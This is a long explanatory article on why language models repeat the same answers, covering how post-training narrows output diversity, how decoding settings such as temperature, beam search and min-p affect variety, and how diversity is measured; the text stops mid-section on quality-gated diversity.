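# Getting distinct answers from language models, and how fine-tuning narrows them

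## Base models, post-training and what counts as a distinct answer

A chat model asked the same open question several times often gives nearly the same answer each time. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the one about coffee filing a police report because it got mugged. When asked for five coffee jokes in a single reply, each with a probability, the model produced others, including jokes about a latte in therapy and a cold brew on a gap year.

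Repetition among a model's answers comes from decoding, the procedure that picks words from the model's predictions, and from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. People who want ten story ideas tend to notice the problem first, but it also affects red-teamers, who look for harmful behaviour before users run into it, and anyone who treats agreement among answers as a sign of high model confidence.

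### From tokens to whole answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A decoding program picks one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities along the way. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the standard factorisation, which for a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens becomes:

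P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Every prompt therefore has a distribution over whole answers. There are far too many possible answers to list, so people learn about the distribution by sampling.

Small differences in token probability compound over the length of an answer. If each token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.99, the answer comes up word for word in about 60% of draws. If each has a probability of 0.9, it comes up in about one draw in 200. A model that becomes only slightly more confident at each token can therefore go from almost never repeating an answer to repeating it most of the time. Temperature, the number that divides the token scores before sampling, can sharpen or flatten these probabilities, but it only rescales the scores that the trained model produces.

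### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it treats a question as the start of a document. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base received an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to write about Jeb Bush, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences.

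"Base" is a looser label than it used to be, because a recent base model may have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before anyone compares it with its tuned version. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, with the data and intermediate versions from every stage. Its base models go through a "midtraining" phase on 100 billion tokens, and the developers deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in that mix to prepare the models for post-training.

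Post-training is all training after the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, using the same next-token objective as in base-model training. The examples can come from people or from other models. The reasoning version of Olmo 3, for instance, was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*).

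Preference tuning uses judgements of which of two or more answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to score answers in line with those judgements, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, to increase the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

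Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgement with a check that a program can run, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. Lambert counts it among the main areas of innovation in post-training.

Reinforcement learning can push a model towards nonsensical text that scores well. Many recipes therefore include a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT version. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the reference model's. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to the reference. The penalty is optional, and Karouzos and colleagues note that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage omits it.

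Olmo 3's two assistant lines, Think and Instruct, are trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, while a third line, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Commercial recipes are more complicated. Lambert describes some from 2026 in which developers train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then teach a single final model to match them all. To test whether one stage made a model repetitive, researchers need the versions from before and after that stage, which most developers do not release.

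### Mode collapse and its first suspect

The mode of a distribution is its most probable value. Mode collapse in a language model means that its outputs concentrate on one or a few answers when many would be acceptable. A model that always gives Paris as the capital of France has not collapsed, because the question has only one correct answer. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website, argues that tuning often improves the default answer, while the loss of variety shows only across many outputs.

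The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator is trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real. The generator can end up producing little besides a few images that pass this test. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, extended the term to language models.

Janus compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. To the question "Are bugs real?" the tuned model kept replying that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on individual tokens. The base model's replies varied widely. When the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Janus also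 rewrote parts of the tuned model's reply about bugs and had it continue from there. It usually accommodated the change and then returned to almost the same ending. Raising the temperature did not add much variety, but changing the prompt did. Question-and-answer formats tended to make replies less varied, while a simulated Python session produced a much flatter spread of random numbers.

The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF", which was wrong. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and withdrew that explanation but kept the observations. A commenter there relays OpenAI's later description of the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account, and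 identifies text-davinci-002's successor, text-davinci-003, as the true RLHF model.

This does not entirely rule out RLHF as a cause. According to another commenter on the correction, Jan Leike of OpenAI wrote that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on their outputs could have reproduced the effects of that training.

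A 2023 follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, asked text-davinci-003 the same question about random numbers and found that its answers did not concentrate on 97. Over four prompts, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy (a measure of how widely probability spreads over the options) than the tuned models. Four prompts on one model family are weak evidence, and the post acknowledges that the GPT-4 technical report, which appeared soon afterwards, shows RLHF lowering entropy on test questions. Still, the two episodes make it hard to treat mode collapse as specific to RLHF, because the model that made it famous had been trained with supervised fine-tuning.

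One commenter on the follow-up objected to using next-token entropy as the measure. A model could have many words open to it at each step, and so have high entropy, but still end every story at a wedding party. Whether such a model has collapsed depends on what counts as a different answer.

### Wording, content and stance

Answers can differ in wording, content or stance. If the question is whether a city should close its centre to cars, "Yes, because the air would be cleaner" and "It should, since that would cut pollution" differ only in wording. "Yes, because children could walk to school safely" has the same stance but different content. "No, because shops would lose customers" differs in stance as well. Similar wording doesn't reliably show that two answers agree, since they can share every word except "not".

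Karouzos and colleagues measured these kinds of variety separately, using 16 answers per prompt from each of 13 Olmo 3 models. On creative-writing prompts, the score for varied words and phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the score for semantic diversity, meaning variety in the answers' content, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A test that counts only distinct phrases would therefore have shown an improvement, even though the stories had become more alike in content.

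Differences in stance are harder to interpret. The researchers used the PRISM dataset to test for a range of perspectives on contested topics. The Think model had 78% less semantic diversity than the base model, but an automatic classifier found more contradiction than agreement among the Think model's answers. The researchers could not tell whether the model was expressing a real range of positions or contradicting itself.

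### Independent draws and enumerated answers

How answers are collected matters as much as how they are compared. Independent draws come from sending the same prompt repeatedly, each time in a fresh context. Every answer comes from the same distribution, P(y | x), so the share of draws that give an answer estimates its probability. Enumerated answers come from asking the model for several different answers in one context. Each answer depends on the ones before it, so their frequencies don't estimate how likely the model is to give each answer to the original prompt.

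Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked a model to name a US state, and it answered California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. At those rates, five independent requests will all return California about 77% of the time, and the first Ohio will take 500 requests on average. If the model is instead asked for five different states in one reply and follows the instruction, at least four will be states other than California, and some will probably be states that hundreds of separate requests would have missed. The list shows which answers the model can give, but California's share of it, at most a fifth, is not an estimate of how often the model gives that answer when asked for one state. Estimating that requires repeated separate requests.

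A state that is missing from a list of five might well appear in a list of fifty, so its absence from the shorter list proves little. But Zhang and colleagues found that quality declines when a model is asked for too many answers at once. Telling a tuned model to vary its answers also doesn't necessarily restore the diversity that tuning removed. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base models with instruction-tuned ones on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The tuned models wrote single stories on request, wrote stories after brainstorming ideas, and wrote several stories in a shared context under an instruction to be diverse. Under all three procedures, their stories were substantially less semantically diverse than those of the base models.

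If a user types "tell another joke about coffee" five times in the same conversation, the model writes five separate replies, but they are enumerated answers because the earlier jokes are in its context each time. Five separate requests that each use a different persona sample five different distributions. In the method that gives *Verbalized Sampling* its name, the model lists answers with a probability beside each one. It writes those probabilities as text, so they need to be checked against actual draws before anyone treats them as frequencies.

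Independent draws are the right tool for predicting what users will see, or for judging a model's uncertainty from how much its answers agree. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, also requires them. A writer looking for plots doesn't need to know how often each answer occurs and gains nothing from repeats, so an enumerated list serves better. Red-teaming needs both a varied list of attack prompts, to help find a weakness, and repeated draws on each prompt, to show how often it succeeds.

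## Why greedy and low-temperature decoding repeat the same answer

A function called softmax turns a language model's token scores into probabilities, and temperature enters at that point. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Any other temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A token that is twice as likely as another at T = 1 is therefore 4 times as likely at T = 0.5 and 32 times as likely at T = 0.2.

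Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Chance that five draws all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 86% |

At T = 0.2, five draws can all return the same answer even though the other two answers have a combined probability of 40% at T = 1, so identical answers at this setting don't show that the model puts little probability on alternatives. Answer C comes up in one draw out of ten at T = 1 but only about once in 8,000 at T = 0.2. Repeated draws estimate the model's own distribution only at T = 1, and at other temperatures they estimate a distorted version. As T approaches zero, the probability of answer A approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

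### The likeliest token and the likeliest answer

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, but the result isn't always the most likely answer. In a hypothetical example adapted from *Reasoning with Sampling* by Karan and Du (2025), a model is asked for an American city and answers New York with probability 0.40, San Francisco with 0.35 and San Diego with 0.25. If each word is one token, the first token is "San" with probability 0.60 and "New" with 0.40. Greedy decoding therefore always picks "San" and then "Francisco", even though New York is the most likely answer.

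Low temperatures have the same bias. The table compares applying a temperature of 0.5 to each token, as decoding software does, with applying it to the probabilities of whole answers.

| Answer | Original probability | T = 0.5 on each token | T = 0.5 on whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| San Francisco | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| San Diego | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The difference comes from the rescaling. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the algebra. With α = 1/T, token-by-token sampling assigns an answer y the probability p(y)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …), where each Z is the sum that rescales one step and depends on the tokens chosen so far. Applying temperature to whole answers gives p(y)^α / Z, with the same Z for every answer. In the city example, the first step divides all three answers by 0.52. At the second step, Z is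 1 after "New", which has only one continuation, and 0.51 after "San". Dividing by 0.51 almost doubles the probabilities of the two San answers relative to New York. In general, a low token temperature favours openings that lead to many moderately probable answers over an opening that leads to one probable answer.

Karan and Du also built a sampler that approximates applying temperature to whole answers. It repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to the model's probabilities for both. On maths problems, base models sampled this way came close to models trained with reinforcement learning with one attempt per problem, and beat them with many. So the answer that ordinary low-temperature decoding repeats depends partly on the decoding procedure and may not be the model's most probable answer.

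### Beam search and diverse beam search

Beam search keeps the B highest-scoring partial answers, where B is the beam width, rather than committing to a single first token. At each step it extends all of them with every possible token, adds up the log-probabilities, and keeps the best B. In the city example, with a beam width of two, it keeps both "San" and "New", and then ranks New York first and San Francisco second. On longer answers it can still discard the beginning of the most likely answer.

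Beam search returns several answers, but they are usually near-duplicates. Most of them grow out of one high-scoring beginning, as Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) explain in *Diverse Beam Search*, and differ only slightly towards the end. Their alternative splits the beam into groups. At each step the first group proceeds as usual, and each later group scores its options by

log-probability + λ × dissimilarity from the earlier groups

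The simplest version lowers a token's score each time an earlier group has chosen it at the same position. In the city example with two groups of one beam each, the first group produces San Francisco. In the second group, "San" leads "New" by 0.41 in log-probability before the penalty, so a penalty of 0.5 switches the answer to New York.

Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values of λ between 0.2 and 0.8 worked for most of their tasks, which included image captioning and translation. Much higher values overrode the model's probabilities and produced ungrammatical text. A penalty on shared tokens is limited for open questions because a paraphrase of the same answer can avoid it. The method can use other measures of dissimilarity, such as the distance between numerical representations of sentences.

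*Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) scores the candidates as a set. It builds a matrix of how the candidates relate to each other and selects the subset with the largest determinant, which shrinks when two candidates are alike. In translation experiments, it produced more varied sets than ordinary beam search with little loss in BLEU, a standard score for overlap with reference translations.

These searches are useful for finding alternatives, but their outputs aren't independent draws. With fixed settings, a beam search returns the same set each time, apart from numerical error.

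### Why greedy runs can still differ

In theory, greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, but on real servers it often doesn't. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post, the AI company Thinking Machines gave an open Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the date of Feynman's birth. After that, 992 placed the birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

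The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and the model then predicts every later token from different text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two greedy runs diverging this way. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

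Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues point to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor. Thinking Machines disputes this, because the calculations in a model's forward pass repeat exactly when the inputs and the batch are the same. It says the order changes because servers process requests in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. When Thinking Machines replaced the software with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

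Numerical differences can greatly affect the accuracy of models that write long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran four models greedily on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 maths competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't produce long reasoning, varied by less than 2 points even in the 16-bit format.

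Greedy decoding is still not a useful source of variety. Rounding changes the output only where two tokens are nearly tied. How often each answer appears also depends on the server's load as well as on the model, so the 8 replies that began with "New York City" don't mean that the model gives those words a probability of 0.8%.

### What a higher temperature lets in

Raising the temperature moves probability towards less likely tokens, and at most points in a text only a small fraction of the vocabulary is suitable. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that attributes rainbows to the "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of" something. When the temperature rises from T = 1 to T = 3, the probability of "light" falls from 98.3% to 34.4%, while that of "water" rises from 0.1% to 3.4%.

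A longer answer has more chances to go wrong. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a bad token from 0.1% to 1% at each step, the chance that a 200-token answer contains no bad tokens falls from 82% to 13%. A single bad token can also make the rest of the answer worse, because the model continues from the text it has already written.

Truncation methods try to prevent this by removing unlikely tokens before each draw and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, whether the distribution is steep or flat. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the likeliest token until the combined probability reaches p, so it keeps few tokens when the distribution is steep and many when it is flat. Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced, sets a cutoff relative to the likeliest token:

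keep token v if p(v) ≥ p_base × p_max

With p_base set to 0.1, the min-p cutoff for the rainbow sentence at T = 3 is 3.44%, which keeps "light" and "sunlight" and narrowly excludes "water". Top-p still allows "water" and "moisture". After "The battle that ensued", where many continuations make sense, the most likely token has a probability of only 11.9% at T = 3. The min-p cutoff therefore drops to about 1.2%, and "lasted", "between", "left" and other tokens remain available.

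Truncation only removes options, so at T = 1 it makes sampling less varied. Any gain in variety has to come from the higher temperature it makes usable.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral 7B at T = 1.5 scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. But both did much better at T = 0.7, where min-p scored 35.2% and top-p 36.1%. On GPQA, a science test with four answer options per question, min-p still scored 24.6% at T = 3, while top-p fell to 0.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so the min-p result suggests little more than that the model could still produce a readable answer.

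The researchers also asked people to rate sets of three stories for quality and diversity, and reported that min-p did better than top-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and found that the original paper had left out a third of the scores, which were for plain temperature sampling. They made 12 comparisons between min-p and the other two methods, using the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after a correction for the number of tests. In the revised version of the original paper, plain sampling at T = 1 scores 7.96 out of 10 for quality and 7.66 for diversity, and min-p scores 8.02 and 7.74, differences smaller than the standard errors.

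Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study, using complete stories and a different scoring guide, and said it supported their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p led only in settings where every method scored below its best. They also ran GSM8K on nine model families and sizes, with 31 temperatures and equal amounts of tuning for each method. Min-p was mostly indistinguishable from the other methods. After a correction to the prompt format, it outperformed them on 2 of 12 models.

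The original paper cites independent replications of its high-temperature results, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that there is weak evidence of a benefit there. The evidence therefore supports a fairly narrow use for min-p, which is to limit the damage when the temperature is very high. It doesn't show that people who want varied, good answers should choose such a temperature.

### When the answers themselves are concentrated

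Even a cutoff that removed every unsuitable token wouldn't make an unlikely answer common. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a US state, it answered California 95% of the time. If the state's name is a single token, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 still leaves California with 79% and raises Texas from about 5% to only 18%. If 10,000 unsuitable tokens shared 0.01% of the original probability, they would have about 45% at temperature 2. Raising the temperature can therefore fill the output with unsuitable tokens long before it makes the reasonable answers equally common. Truncation would remove those tokens, but California would go back to 79%.

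Stories are harder still to vary, because a plot doesn't depend on one token and a higher temperature may mostly reword the same plot. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compares an ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with one trained to write more varied stories. Higher temperatures increased the semantic distance between stories by similar amounts for both models, but the distance was still smaller for the ordinary model at T = 1.2 than for the other at T = 0.8. Even in the model trained for variety, raising the temperature made names, style and tone only slightly more varied and hardly changed the range of genres.

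Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked people and GPT-4o for fitness product ideas and classified the ideas by meaning, so that differences in wording wouldn't count. Raising the temperature did not close the gap in diversity between the model and the people.

More randomness can reduce variety in meaning. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), language models responded to one another over many turns. Within a conversation, semantic diversity was generally highest at intermediate temperatures and lower at both extremes. According to the paper, once the text becomes incoherent, later replies have less to build on, so the conversation can't develop in a distinct direction even though its words vary.

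Some studies have found that raising the temperature increases variety. In *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), Llama 3 8B generated more varied molecules as the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.0, without producing more invalid ones. Variety continued to increase at 1.25 and 1.5, but validity and success at meeting the task's requirements fell noticeably. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also found gains in variety from temperatures up to 2.0. However, sampling answers at T = 1.0 while the model thought in several languages gave about as much variety as thinking in English at T = 2.0. A moderate increase in temperature is worth trying when the model already gives reasonable alternatives a fair amount of probability, but it helps little when training has concentrated that probability on one kind of answer.

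Low-temperature decoding can also cause repetition inside a single long answer, where the model gets stuck in a loop. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* uses "mode collapse" for this problem as well. It argues that rules based only on token probabilities can't reliably fix the problem, and its method instead weakens self-reinforcing patterns in the model's internal activity. This evidence is about loops within one text, not about whether separate requests return the same answer.

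### Changing the temperature from token to token

A single temperature treats every position in a text alike, although a story's opening word leaves more room for choice than the result of a subtraction. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, measure the cost of sampling at a particular position. If x is the text so far, their "sampling risk" is

risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

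Here R(x) is the accuracy of the final answer if the model continues greedily from x. The second term is the average accuracy if it first samples one token, v, and then continues greedily. In one of the paper's examples, a model is adding up the cost of sports equipment and has to write the price of a pair of cleats. If it writes 20, it reaches the correct total of 115, but if it samples 30, it ends up with 105.

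The researchers trained a small classifier to predict these risky positions from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Their decoder takes the likeliest token wherever the classifier predicts high risk, and samples at the chosen temperature everywhere else, with min-p as a safeguard. They plotted accuracy against diversity over a range of temperatures and measured the area under the curve. On GSM8K, the area was 0.42 for their method and 0.38 for min-p alone. On a harder set of maths problems, the areas were 0.30 and 0.25 respectively. They found that no existing sampler was clearly best, which agrees with the reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues.

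Their results also show a weakness in the assumption behind min-p. Min-p admits more tokens when the distribution is flat, on the assumption that a flat distribution means many good continuations. But in these maths problems, the positions with high sampling risk tended to have flat distributions too. A flat distribution may reflect uncertainty about which of several numbers is right, and admitting more of them will then produce more wrong answers. A method that adjusts temperature by entropy has the same problem, and it did worse than min-p on all three tests, though only slightly on the third.

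The classifier used in selective sampling works only with the model it was built for, and training it requires problems with answers that a program can check. Nobody has an equivalent label for where a story goes wrong. The researchers measured diversity mainly by counting distinct sequences of words in correct solutions, so some of the gain may be in wording. The method makes a higher temperature safer, but it doesn't change which answers the model favours.

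### Models with no temperature setting

Some current services don't let users change the temperature when a model is reasoning. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2, whose reasoning is always on. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* tried to set gpt-5-nano's temperature to 0.1 and got an error message that the model accepts only the default value of 1. A user-compiled table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists sampling settings as generally unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models. GPT-5.2 is a partial exception because it accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none", which is the default according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*.

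Users of these reasoning modes can still sample the same prompt repeatedly, but they have to change the prompt or switch models to get a wider range of answers.

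## Measuring how varied a set of answers is

People need a measure of variety to tell whether a new prompt or a different model gives a wider range of answers, but common measures can rank the same two sets of answers in opposite orders. Suppose two models each answer the question "How should I spend a free afternoon?" five times.

| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| Go for a walk. | You could spend it baking bread. |
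| Take a stroll outdoors. | You could spend it visiting friends. |
| Why not ramble somewhere green? | You could spend it learning chess. |
| Stretch your legs along the river. | You could spend it watching films. |
| Head out on foot and wander. | You could spend it planting tulips. |

Model A gives one suggestion in five wordings, while Model B gives five suggestions in one sentence pattern. Model B would be more useful to someone looking for ideas, but a measure that counts distinct words gives Model A a higher score.

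### Counting words and phrases

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set divided by the total number. Model A's answers contain 25 words, 24 of them different, so their distinct-1 score is 0.96. Model B's answers contain 30 words, 14 of them different, so their score is 0.47.

Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer, because words start to recur. If someone draws 100 words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, about 95 will be different, for a score of 0.95. With 1,000 draws, only about 632 will be different, and the score drops to 0.63 although the source is the same. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for this with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). For N different tokens among C in total, and a vocabulary of V tokens,

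EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

The denominator is the number of different tokens that C random draws would produce on average if every token were equally likely. Both random samples therefore score 1. Tokens in real language are far from equally likely, and Liu and colleagues found that EAD scores still fell with length on Twitter posts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing EAD as independent of length.

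Self-BLEU, which Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Texygen*, scores each answer by its overlap with the others and averages the scores, so a high score means a repetitive set. It measures overlap with BLEU, which normally compares a translation with reference translations, and uses the other answers as the references. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, which makes the measure impractical for large collections. The ranking of models can also depend on the length of the n-grams. In the *Texygen* tests, the model LeakGAN was more repetitive than TextGAN with n-grams of up to two words, less repetitive with up to three, and more repetitive again with up to four. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work that found self-BLEU weak at detecting mode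 collapse.

### Comparing meanings pair by pair

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. Mean pairwise distance is the average of

1 − cosine similarity

over all pairs of answers. With a good embedding model, it would rate Model B's answers as more varied than Model A's.

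However, the mean distance doesn't reliably show how many different ideas a set contains. Suppose 16 answers fall into equal groups, with identical answers inside each group and unrelated ideas in different groups. The mean distance is 0.53 for two groups, 0.80 for four and 0.93 for eight, so each doubling of the number of ideas adds less. A set with 15 identical answers and one unrelated answer has a mean distance of 0.125, the same as a set of 16 slight rewordings in which every pair has a similarity of 0.875.

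Embeddings can also place "yes" and "no" answers close together when both discuss the same subject. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier can tell them apart because it predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) run such a classifier on every pair of answers in both directions. Their score adds 1 for each contradiction and subtracts 1 for each implication, while neutral results leave it unchanged.

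This measure is useful for detecting differences in stance, but it can miss differences in content. Baking bread is compatible with visiting friends, so an accurate classifier could label every pair of Model B's answers neutral and give the set a score of 0, while a plain "yes" and a plain "no" would score 2. The sum also grows with the number of pairs, so scores are only comparable between sets of the same size. Contradictions may also reflect incoherence rather than a real range of positions.

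### The Vendi score

Ecologists describe the diversity of a habitat by its effective number of species, which is lower when one species dominates. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, apply the same idea to any set of items for which someone can define similarity. For n answers, the calculation starts with an n × n table, K, that holds the similarity of every pair, with 1 for each answer compared with itself. It divides the table by n and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can go into the formula for entropy:

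Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

When answers fall into groups that are unrelated to each other, and the answers within each group are identical, each non-zero eigenvalue is one group's share of the set. If 16 answers split evenly into two such groups, both eigenvalues are 0.5, the entropy is 0.693, and the Vendi score is exp(0.693) = 2. If 15 answers are identical and one is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 0.9375 and 0.0625, the entropy is 0.0605 + 0.1733 = 0.2338, and the score is about 1.26. Four equal groups score 4 and eight score 8, so the Vendi score doesn't level off as mean distance does.

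The score depends on the definition of similarity. If two answers count as identical when they make the same suggestion and unrelated otherwise, Model A scores 1 and Model B scores 5. If similarity is the cosine between word counts, Model A scores 4.9 and Model B scores 2.6.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures that work on embeddings. They built series of datasets that differed only in the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over the topics, or how far apart the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the best measure was Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and summarises its structure. Its average rank correlation with the true order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance correlated only about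 half as well on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data, and the researchers advise against using it. However, each dataset had 10,000 items, so the ranking of the measures may not hold for 16 answers to one prompt.

### Counting ideas and covering a known list

Another approach is to count ideas directly. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. Their program takes a model's answers one at a time and compares each with a random member of every existing group. It puts the answer in the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The number of groups among k answers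 is the distinct_k score. (Semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, also begins by grouping answers by meaning.)

The benchmark has 100 prompts that the researchers chose and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. It uses ten independently sampled answers per prompt, at a temperature of 1. The classifier may match answer 1 with answer 2 and answer 2 with answer 3, but not 1 with 3, so the count of distinct answers can depend on their order.

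Any count of ideas also depends on the rules for counting. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another language model label what each one compared time to. Most replies gave one metaphor, but 132 gave several. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 when the researchers counted every metaphor and 1.9 when they left out those 132 replies. Counting "tide" and "river" as the same comparison would lower both figures.

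Coverage is the share of all acceptable answers that a model produces. A list of five different US states covers 10% of the 50. One hundred independent draws from the model that nearly always answers California will cover about two states on average, or 4%. Coverage ignores frequency, so a state counts the same whether it comes up once or 95 times. Friedman and Dieng found image generators that produced every category in a dataset but were less diverse than the dataset. Measuring coverage also requires a complete list of acceptable answers, which nobody has for most open questions.

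### Keeping nonsense out of the score

A program that strings words together at random will do very well on distinct-n, and its outputs may also have very different embeddings. Quality gating prevents this by counting variety only among answers that reach a set standard. In its simplest form, from Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, the score for K answers is

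gated diversity = number of different valid answers / K

If 12 of 16 answers are valid and express five ideas between them, the score is 5/16, or 0.31. Shypula and colleagues applied this to 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned an output for every test input, and two programs were the same if all their outputs matched. For stories, they used a language model to rate quality and similarity from 0 to 1, and set the distance between two stories at

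quality₁ × quality₂ × (1 − similarity)

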